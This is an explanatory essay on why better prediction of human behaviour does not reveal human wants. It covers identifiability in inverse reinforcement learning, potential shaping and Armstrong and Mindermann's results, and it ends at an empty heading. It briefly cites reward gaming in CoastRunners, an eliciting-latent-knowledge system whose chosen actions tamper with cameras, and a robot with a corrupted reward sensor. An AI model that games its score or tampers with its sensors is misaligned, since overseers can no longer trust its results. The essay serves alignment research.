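# Why greater predictive accuracy does not yield knowledge of what humans want

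## What the claim says, and a small example

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can predict a person's behaviour accurately without correctly representing what that person wants. Many combinations of wants, beliefs and mistakes lead to the same behaviour, so even a very long record of what someone does may not be enough to determine what they want. This matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue aims that people actually have, because one long-standing proposal is to let a system learn its aims by observing people instead of having programmers write them down.

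The proposal is attractive because hand-written aims often go wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which a program trained to maximise its score went round in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. The score was a poor stand-in for winning. Value specification is the task of setting an AI system's aims to match what people want. If behaviour revealed what people want, better prediction of behaviour would gradually accomplish this task.

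Predictions of human behaviour are improving. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and data from social science experiments. On answers held back from training, its mean accuracy over 29 domains was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose language models. Predictors could still become much more accurate, but even one that made no avoidable errors would not give us knowledge of what people want.

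### The terms

A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including what people will do. Usage varies a little. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes world models as compact representations of an environment that let a system predict how the environment may change, while *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models built mainly to interpret the present situation from models built mainly to forecast. Neither account includes a judgment of which future would be good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a world model as the possible states, the available actions, a starting state and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. This is the standard mathematical description of a step-by-step decision task, without the scoring.

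A reward function represents what someone wants by assigning a number to situations and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. If a woman checks her phone on seven nights in ten, that 70% is part of her policy. The planner is the process that turns a person's reward function into her policy, and it includes her biases and lapses of memory, so two people who want the same things will behave differently if one of them is forgetful.

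Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with imitation learning, which copies a policy without assuming that the copied actions are good. Economists have worked on much the same inference for decades because they want to know how people would respond to an untried tax or price.

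The inference can succeed only if the reward function is identifiable, meaning that enough data, combined with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. For example, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten cannot tell what the numbers are, and measuring the sum more precisely will not help.

Any such inference needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. For two options whose values differ by d, the probability of choosing the better one is the logistic function

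P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

The rationality parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, her chance of picking the worse one approaches zero. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats this as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

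### A phone at bedtime

Suppose a woman who could go to sleep scrolls on her phone instead on 70% of nights. With β set to 1, an observer can invert the formula to calculate the difference in value between the two options from these frequencies. Rawat and Rust show for the general case that this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities. In this example, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

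In Model A, that number measures what she wants, so she prefers scrolling by 0.847 and makes no mistake beyond the ordinary noise. In Model B, she prefers sleep by 1, but a temptation worth 1.847 pulls her towards the phone. The temptation affects her choice but is not part of what she wants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Scrolling, by 0.847 | Sleep, by 1 |
| Temptation towards the phone | 0 | 1.847 |
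| Net pull towards the phone | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Predicted chance of scrolling | 70% | 70% |
| Expected log loss per choice | 0.611 nats | 0.611 nats |
| Help that follows | Leave the phone by the bed | Lock the phone at bedtime |

Log loss is a common score for predictions like these. For each night, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats, and lower is better. Both models score 0.357 on a night of scrolling and 1.204 on a night of sleep, for an average of 0.611 when she scrolls on 70% of nights. No model can get a lower average if that 70% is all there is to know about her.

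More nights of the same data cannot distinguish the models, because each night multiplies the likelihood of both by the same factor, 0.7 or 0.3. The ratio of the likelihoods stays at one no matter how many nights there are. An observer who started out thinking Model B twice as plausible as Model A should therefore still think so. Yet a helper who acts on the wrong model does harm, either by taking away something she enjoys or by encouraging a habit she wants to break.

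Psychologists have found that real people also stay up late for different reasons. *Why we postpone sleep*, an article on bedtime procrastination, cites a qualitative study by Nauts and colleagues that sorted these reasons into three kinds. Some people stay up deliberately to reclaim a few free hours at the end of the day, which is close to Model A. Others lose track of time, which is closer to Model B. A third group puts off going to bed strategically, and the article suggests this may describe people with insomnia, who dread lying awake. They fit neither model well, since they may want very much to sleep but expect not to.

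To separate such cases, a researcher needs evidence other than a log of evenings. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 field experiment in which an app recorded the screen time of around 2,000 American adults. The economists let some participants set daily limits on particular apps, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 89% did, and the group's average social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would also pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which makes little sense for someone who simply likes scrolling. In the other intervention, the economists paid people to cut their use, and six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

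Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. About 42% of people did not want to change the time they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth, so Model A and Model B probably each describe some people. The study recruited its volunteers through Facebook advertisements, and they do not represent all American adults. The 31% estimate also depends on judging that the plan a person makes the day before expresses what she wants and that scrolling beyond it is a lapse, and usage logs do not contain that judgement.

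### What "want" can mean

That judgement is possible only because "want" has several meanings. Gabriel lists six things that an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, and moral values. For prediction, the main contrast is among what a person chooses, says she wants, and endorses on reflection.

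Choices are plentiful and easy to record. But people choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction. Gabriel adds, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Choices also give little information about what people want in emergencies and other situations they rarely face.

What people say they want can also be wrong. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people believed that urgency determined when they wanted an AI system to draft an email, but their choices followed how much effort the email would take. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively through their choices than through written instructions, but often did not recognise which method worked better for them. Asking the woman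 with the phone what she wants would be sensible, but her answer would be only one more piece of evidence.

Reflective endorsement is harder to observe. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a person still approves of what happened when she judges it by her later preferences. Her answer depends on when she is asked. The next morning she may regret the scrolling, but ten years later she may remember those evenings fondly as the only free time she had.

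Whether the claim holds depends largely on what "want" means. If it only means "choose", Model A is correct by definition, and anyone who can predict her evenings well already knows most of what she wants. But if people can act against their own wants, as nearly everyone believes, at least about themselves, then predicting her choices is not the same as knowing what she wants.

### The easy goal inference problem

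Even complete knowledge of the woman's behaviour may not be enough to work out what she wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, considered this case in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagined a system with unlimited computation and access to a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The system must then "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He called this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, and he judged it wide open.

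The table contains more information than a log of her evenings. It covers what she would do for five dollars, what she would do on holiday, and what she would say if someone asked her at breakfast whether she regretted the night before. It records both the scrolling and the regret as things she does, but it doesn't mark which responses express her wants and which are errors.

Christiano considers modelling mistakes the hard part. To help a person do better than she would alone, a system must depart from her policy somewhere, and it needs a model of her mistakes to determine where. Predicting her behaviour more accurately does not provide that model. A system that follows a model of her behaviour copies her more closely as the model improves, and at perfect accuracy it copies her exactly, including her mistakes. Ordinary machine learning cannot solve this by training on examples, because although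 a developer can check a predicted choice against the choice the person made, nobody has a set of correct answers about which choices were mistakes.

Existing models of human error are crude for this task. They mostly add random noise to otherwise sensible choices, as noisy rationality does. Christiano doubts that a realistic account of how people depart from their goals would be any easier to write than a complete account of human behaviour. He also takes seriously the possibility that the question is badly posed. A scientist asked what the human brain is optimising might well reply "reproductive success", which is a principled answer but useless for working out what people want.

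A system meant only to imitate people avoids all this. It needs only the policy, and an imitation of the woman would scroll on 70% of nights without anyone having to decide whether she should. Imitating experts can be very useful. Inferred rewards also work well where people choose more or less sensibly and a simple error model is roughly right. Christiano gives the example of driving from one place to another. Rawat and Rust report a similar success at large scale, in which Google Maps used IRL on 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Running a company or designing a city are harder cases, because the consequences spread widely and people make errors that no simple noise term describes. Imitation is not enough for these tasks either, because people would like AI systems to do them better than human experts.

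Armstrong and Mindermann later made the same generous assumption, that a system already predicts a person perfectly. They proved that any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that prediction does not yield knowledge of wants covers three claims, which rest on different evidence. One is that behaviour does not determine wants. This is a claim about identifiability, so it needs a proof, and whether it holds always depends on assumptions. Models A and B prove it for one woman and one choice. If we assume that temptation played no part, only Model A remains, and the dispute is then about whether that assumption is true.

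A further claim is that better prediction need not bring the inferred wants closer to the truth. Suppose a predictor gains access to the woman's work schedule. Half of her nights follow a late shift, and on those she scrolls 90% of the time, against 50% on the others. Using the schedule improves the predictions, lowering the expected log loss from 0.611 to about 0.51 nats. In Model A, she now prefers the phone by 2.197 after a late shift and is indifferent on other nights. In Model B, she still prefers sleep by 1 every night, and the temptation is 3.197 after a late shift and 1 on other nights. The two models still predict equally well, and they differ as much as before about what she wants.

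In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The eight models they compared most closely ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, yet scored within 0.028 nats of one another on new participants in the same experiments. This may mean the models had reached the limit of what is predictable. Oh and Gobet still conclude that such models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice.

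The claim is worded "need not" because better models of people often do help. *Human irrationality* (2021) cites earlier work in which a more accurate model of how people behave led to better inference of their rewards. That work improved the account of how wants turn into actions, which is where Models A and B differ. A lower log loss does not by itself show that this account has improved.

The remaining claim is that a system can represent what people want without aiming for it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what its cameras will show and picks the actions whose predicted pictures look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may contain the information that the pictures are false, but this doesn't affect the choice, because the system chooses by how the pictures look. A phone app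 could fail the woman in the same way. If its designers built it to maximise minutes of use, it would use an accurate estimate that she would rather be asleep mainly to predict when she is about to put the phone down, so that it can send a notification then.

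## Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions

Model B fits the woman with the phone only because it assumes that temptation pulls her away from what she wants. Suppose instead that she always does what best serves her wants. Her behaviour still fits many reward functions. The simplest assigns zero reward to every action in every situation. If that were her reward function, she would care about nothing, and every policy would be optimal for her, including the one an observer has recorded.

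The problem is as old as IRL. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every situation, the action it picks is worth at least as much in the long run as each alternative. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all. If another reward function satisfies them, so does the same function doubled, and so does any average of two functions that fit, which leaves the observer with a whole region of candidates.

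The ambiguity remains even if we exclude the zero reward, which explains nothing because it fits any behaviour equally well. Different reward functions that each look like a sensible account of a person can also fit the same behaviour.

### Potential shaping

An agent moves from place A to place B. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it may like B or may equally well dislike A. Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a precise version of this ambiguity. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward function r to

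r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Here s is the present situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. E is the average over the situations that might follow. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much a reward shrinks for each step the person waits for it.

The added terms work like a loan. On her way into a situation the person receives γΦ(s′), and one step later, when she acts there, she pays back Φ(s′). Because of discounting, the repayment is worth exactly γΦ(s′) at the moment she takes the loan, so she neither gains nor loses. Along a path through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

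[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels against the second term in the next. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) are left, and the latter shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided Φ is bounded. The person is already in s₀ whichever policy they choose, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

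### A trip from A to B

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. In state A, a person can stop for a reward of 1 or move to state B for no immediate reward. In B she receives a reward of 2 and the process ends. Moving has a discounted value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so she moves.

If Φ(B) = 5 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, the reward for going is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the reward for being in B is 2 − 5 = −3. The total value of going is still 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8. An observer who learned this reward function would predict her behaviour perfectly, but would believe that she likes going to B and dislikes being there.

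Then the road deteriorates, and the trip reaches B only half the time and otherwise ends with nothing. By the true reward, going is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, and she should stop. By the learned reward, it is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.15, so a helper who relied on it would send her anyway. The learned reward adds 4.5 when she sets out but subtracts the offsetting amount only in B, which she fails to reach on half of her trips. If the trip reaches B with probability p, its true worth is 1.8p, while the learned reward makes it 4.5 − 2.7p, which rises as the trip becomes more likely to fail.

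The error would disappear if the learned reward gave the loan on arrival, so that a failed trip earned nothing. Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping, which depends on the situation actually reached, preserves the best policies whatever the dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead from one situation to another). But an observer who has seen only successful trips has no evidence about the reward for a failed one. Skalse and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the rewards for impossible transitions can take any value without affecting behaviour, and on the old road a failed trip was impossible.

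People's choices vary from day to day, but not necessarily because they make mistakes. Economists often assume that a person picks the best option every time, but that passing influences the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a sunny morning, change what each option is worth to her. If these influences follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, her choices fit the noisy rationality formula exactly. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this account and one in which she deliberately randomises give the same choice probabilities, so we cannot tell them apart from any record of her behaviour. With the rationality parameter set to 1, the traveller goes to B 69% of the time under either account.

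The noise rules out the zero reward, because a person with nothing at stake would go only half the time. But there is another trivial solution. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) observe in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward function that fits. It rewards each action exactly according to how likely the person is to take it, so anyone who can predict her can write it down without learning anything more about her.

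| | True reward | Shaped reward | Logarithm of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping in A | 1 | 1 | −1.171 |
| Going to B | 0 | 4.5 | −0.371 |
| Being in B | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of going, good road | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Predicted chance of going, bad road | 48% | 90% | 69% |

On the good road, the three reward functions make the same predictions. On the bad road, the shaped reward predicts that she will go more often than before, while the logarithm of the policy predicts no change because it doesn't include what she finds in B.

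### What her behaviour does determine

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the choice rule, including how noisy it is, and that every action has some chance of occurring. Then two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) established this for economic models of choice over time, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved the corresponding result for IRL.

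Cao and colleagues put it in a form that shows how much freedom is left. The observer may pick any number v(s) as the long-run value of each situation, and exactly one reward function will match both those numbers and the policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and λ, which is 1 divided by the rationality parameter, measures the noise. Many reward functions fit the same policy because there are more unknown rewards than equations. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so only three are independent, and the policy gives only 30 equations. A longer record of behaviour makes these equations more precise but doesn't add new ones.

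*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that more data can improve predictions without correcting every error in the inferred reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the paper proves that the prediction error in excess of the best achievable falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The squared error in the weights falls equally fast when measured on a scale that counts each direction of error by how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. If changing the weights in some direction leaves the fit unchanged, error in that direction counts for nothing on this scale and can stay as large as it was at the start.

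If a person always goes to B, an observer learns even less: going is worth more to her than stopping, but the observer can't tell by how much. Cao and colleagues note that very little can be said about the reward when behaviour never varies. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else would make her behaviour optimal.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. If the observer doesn't know the discount factor, a patient traveller with a factor of 0.9 who finds a reward of 2 in B looks the same as an impatient one with a factor of 0.6 who finds 3, since going is worth 1.8 to both. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the factor as known, because learning it from choices takes additional assumptions or other information. The observer also has to assume that the traveller knows the state of the road, since a traveller who wrongly believes the road is good will seem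 to want B more than she does.

Cao and colleagues point out that an observer also cannot identify the rewards of situations a person cannot reach, because she never acts in them. Someone who has never had the chance to live abroad may have strong feelings about it, but her daily choices at home don't show them unless the observer assumes that she values foreign places the same way as familiar ones.

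### Watching the same person in different conditions

Watching the traveller on the bad road, where the shaped reward failed, would also have let the observer rule that reward out. Let x be the reward of going minus the reward of stopping, and let y be the reward in B. On the good road she goes 69% of the time, so x + 0.9y = 0.8. On the bad road she goes 47.5% of the time, so x + 0.45y = −0.1. Solving the two equations gives y = 2 and x = −1, which are the true values. The shaped reward, with x = 3.5 and y = −3, satisfies the first equation but not the second. The observer still cannot tell whether she gets a bonus for being in A, but she would get it whatever she did.

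Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if the same reward function governs a person's choices under two sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, that differ enough in their effects, the two policies together determine the reward function up to a constant. In practice, the smaller the difference, the more measurement error distorts the estimate. If the second road had failed on only 1% of trips instead of half, the same error in the measured choice frequencies would have distorted the estimate of y about 50 times as much.

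The earlier *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that experiments can remove. If a person chooses without noise, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, as in switching from dollars to cents, or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change their behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and argue that an observer can ignore it. They put the zero reward in the same category, because it fits the data after any number of experiments, and require a method to succeed only with people who care about something. Their second category, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions predict the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour elsewhere.

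They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, which it already passes through on the way to x whenever this adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y, and the distances indicate how much.

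An experimenter with complete control over the dynamics needs very few experiments. She first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. For each remaining situation, she then lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. Since she can test many situations in one experiment and halve the uncertainty each time, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The procedure takes about 27 experiments for a thousand situations and a precision of one hundredth of the range from worst to best.

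Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has that kind of control over a person's life. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings left large errors: the largest error in the estimated value of any square averaged more than 5 points.

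It matters who chooses the environments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh observe that the ambiguity remains when a person and a machine work together in one environment and the task never changes, even if the person can correct the machine's estimate of the reward. They resolve the ambiguity by using several tasks.

### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

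Economists usually have data from only one environment, so they instead assume they know the reward for one action in each situation. In John Rust's model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the economist supplies the cost of replacing an engine. Kang reproduces Magnac and Thesmar's proof that fixing one reward per situation determines all the others, given the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor.

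Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and stresses that it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour under the dynamics that produced the data, but predictions under other dynamics can depend on the anchor. Suppose an economist studying the traveller sets the rewards for stopping and for being in B to zero for convenience. The data then give exactly 0.8 as the reward for going. This model fits behaviour on the good road perfectly, but it predicts 69% on the bad road when the true figure is 48%. Anchors of 1 and 2 would have given the right answer. The anchor makes the solution unique, but whether the solution is true depends on facts about the person that have to come from another source. A bus company knows roughly what an engine costs, but it is much harder to say what an evening without a phone is worth to someone.

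The 2025 paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests one source of such facts. The observer fixes the average reward in each situation, rather than the reward of a single action, and where possible takes that average from separate data on outcomes. For example, an observer studying doctors' decisions could take it from records of how patients fared under standard care.

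Other methods restrict the form of the reward. Shehab and colleagues pick, from all the reward functions that fit, the one that changes least often over time or that needs the fewest features. Adversarial IRL trains one network to distinguish the person's behaviour from an imitation, and tries to separate the lasting reward from the shaping terms as it learns. Kang finds that this method recovers the reward only under four conditions: the reward depends only on the situation, not the action; the same action in the same situation always has the same outcome; the situations are suitably connected and covered by the data; and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The first is a strong claim about what people want, since many people care how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

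### When a partly known reward is good enough

The ambiguity does no harm for many purposes. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Even the logarithm of the policy can serve as the reward function. An observer who knows only how often the traveller goes can therefore work out that always going is worth 0.8 more to her than always stopping. The result also covers some changes to the available choices. If a clinic withdraws one treatment and the effects of the others stay the same, the logarithm of the doctors' old policy is enough to predict what they will prescribe instead.

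When the dynamics change, this guarantee generally no longer holds. Economists have worried about such cases since Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy does, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a reform. IRL researchers have recently studied how many demonstrations they need, and from which settings, to learn a reward that carries over to new dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first goes through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then chooses the ones that should reduce the remaining uncertainty. The method's guarantees cover transfer to any dynamics, and in experiments it needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

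The part of the environment that changes can be other people's behaviour. Suppose rangers patrol the north of a wildlife reserve on half of all days, and poachers don't know which. The rangers can infer from a poacher's choices how attractive the north is on average across all days, but not how much of this comes from the animals and how much from the risk of meeting a ranger. They need to know that before they change the patrols. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games of this kind, a player who only observes responses to one fixed strategy of her own can still end up choosing a poor strategy, even after infinitely many observations. If she varies her strategy to draw out informative responses, her loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions, and no method can improve on that rate apart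 from logarithmic factors.

There is less evidence from outside simulations. The success of Google Maps came on roads that mostly stayed the same. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on how people choose routes and plan their days, and find only limited evidence on actual interventions and on transfer between road networks. They warn that a reward function that reproduces current traffic may still mislead a planner about the effects of a new toll or a road closure.

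Even when planners can watch people under many conditions, the method works only because the observer already knows how the traveller turns wants into choices, and this stays fixed while the roads change. The observer can therefore attribute every change in her behaviour to the road. If the observer also has to learn how she chooses, because people can make mistakes, watching her on new roads may no longer be enough to determine what she wants.

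## If people can make mistakes, any set of wants fits their behaviour

In a paper published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who sees all the traveller's choices but does not know how she makes them. The observer knows the environment and her whole policy, and can already predict what she will do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing.

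The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, with values between −1 and 1, and p is a planner that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If she follows the policy π, a pair is compatible with her behaviour when p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right pair among the compatible ones. The paper assumes that she always does the same thing in the same situation. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a "situation" can include everything that has happened to her so far.

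Without noise, the traveller goes to B when the road is good and stops when it is bad. If we count the state of the road as part of the situation, a single policy covers both cases.

### Every reward function has a planner to match

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any reward function R and any policy π, some planner p gives p(R) = π. Their proof, which they call trivial, takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

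The problem does not depend on planners that ignore what the person wants. Suppose there are N candidate reward functions. The traveller has four possible policies, since she can go or stop on each road, and a planner assigns one of the four to each reward function, so there are 4^N planners. If a particular reward function must produce her actual policy, any policy can still be assigned to each of the other N − 1, which leaves 4^(N−1) planners. Every reward function therefore produces her actual policy under exactly a quarter of all planners. An observer who thought all planners equally likely would learn nothing about her wants from her behaviour.

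Adding a third kind of road would not help. She would then have eight possible policies, and every reward function would still fit her behaviour when paired with an eighth of the planners. When the observer knew how she chose, a second road was enough to rule out the shaped reward. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the ambiguity that arises when the observer doesn't know this as a new kind, alongside the two that Amin and Singh described, because watching someone in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

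Nobody really thinks all planners equally likely, since most of them connect wants to actions at random. But an observer who prefers some planners to others needs a reason. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the last term is how plausible each way of choosing was to begin with. The policy does not supply it.

### How badly a helper can do

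Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who doesn't know what someone wants has no course of action that is fairly safe whatever that person wants. They use a result on a related problem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies machines whose reward readings may be wrong. One of its examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the highest possible reading. If any reading can be wrong in any way, the robot cannot be sure of doing better by baking cakes instead, because the cake reading may be the false one.

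The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, 1 − R. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the helper acts for t steps. Whatever the helper does, its totals under R and 1 − R add up to t. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any course of action could earn under R, and let G be the total the helper earns under R.

- Under R, the helper's regret is M − G.
- Under the mirror image, the best possible total is t − m and the helper earns t − G, so its regret is G − m.

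The two regrets add up to M − m, the worst possible regret under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. If we pick the R for which M − m is largest, then for any course of action, some reward function leaves the helper with at least half the worst possible regret. The observer cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

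Suppose the helper must decide once whether to send the traveller to B, and one option is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If it picks an option, it may pick the wrong one and lose 1. If it tosses a coin, it loses 0.5 on average, whichever option she prefers. Even if the helper knows her entire policy, it can't guarantee a smaller average loss than that.

This bound describes the worst case, not how likely it is. A helper who was 99% sure that she wanted to go, and sent her, would expect to lose only 0.01. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, since allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the readings and the true reward. They take it as a reason to specify that connection, but the assumptions used to do so must be strong enough. They also prove that a learner that tries to correct for false readings can suffer nearly maximal regret even when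 designers have guaranteed that some situations are free of corruption and limited the number of corrupted ones elsewhere.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this argument to personal archives. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but the person prefers different actions in them, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The paper adds that reliable declarations of preference can settle which action the person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would declare but, like someone with Christiano's lookup table, doesn't know which declarations are reliable.

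### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones, and this often gets around results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

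They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing about the person. The table shows them for the traveller, together with the sensible pair and its reversal.

| Pair | How she chooses | What she wants | How to serve that want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Picks the best action in the long run | 1 for stopping, 2 for being in B | Send her on the good road, keep her home on the bad one |
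| Indifferent | Follows a fixed rule, whatever she wants | Nothing | Do anything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | Leave her behaviour alone |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |
| Sensible, reversed | Picks the worst action in the long run | −1 for stopping, −2 for being in B | Keep her home on the good road, send her on the bad one |

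All five pairs predict the same behaviour on both roads. In the reversed pair, for example, stopping is worth −1 on either road. Going is worth −1.8 on the good road, so a traveller who always picks the worst option goes. On the bad road, going is worth −0.9, so she stops.

The degenerate pairs are simple because they take little code to derive from the simplest pair that fits her behaviour. A few lines apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which gives her policy. A few more create a planner that always returns this policy and attach a reward of zero, which gives the indifferent pair. If the simplest pair's program is L bits long and the extra code is c bits long, the indifferent pair needs at most L + c bits, and no compatible pair needs fewer than L. The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, since finding the action with the highest or lowest reward takes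 only a short loop.

Reversing a pair adds just as little complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). The programs differ by two minus signs, so neither is more than c bits longer than the other.

The proofs hold for any programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language reasonable, and admit that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. The condition is mild in practice, because negating a number or looping over a list takes very little code in ordinary programming languages. One could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes pages, but that would build the answer into the language.

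Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. One could penalise slow programs, since the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for each action it considers. But the indifferent pair would stay near the minimum complexity, and so would the other two if the planner could read the reward function's code. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity does not rule out the indifferent one. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal account of the result, points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it only suggestive about regularisation, the penalties that engineers use to keep a trained model from fitting noise.

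### The part that remains a conjecture

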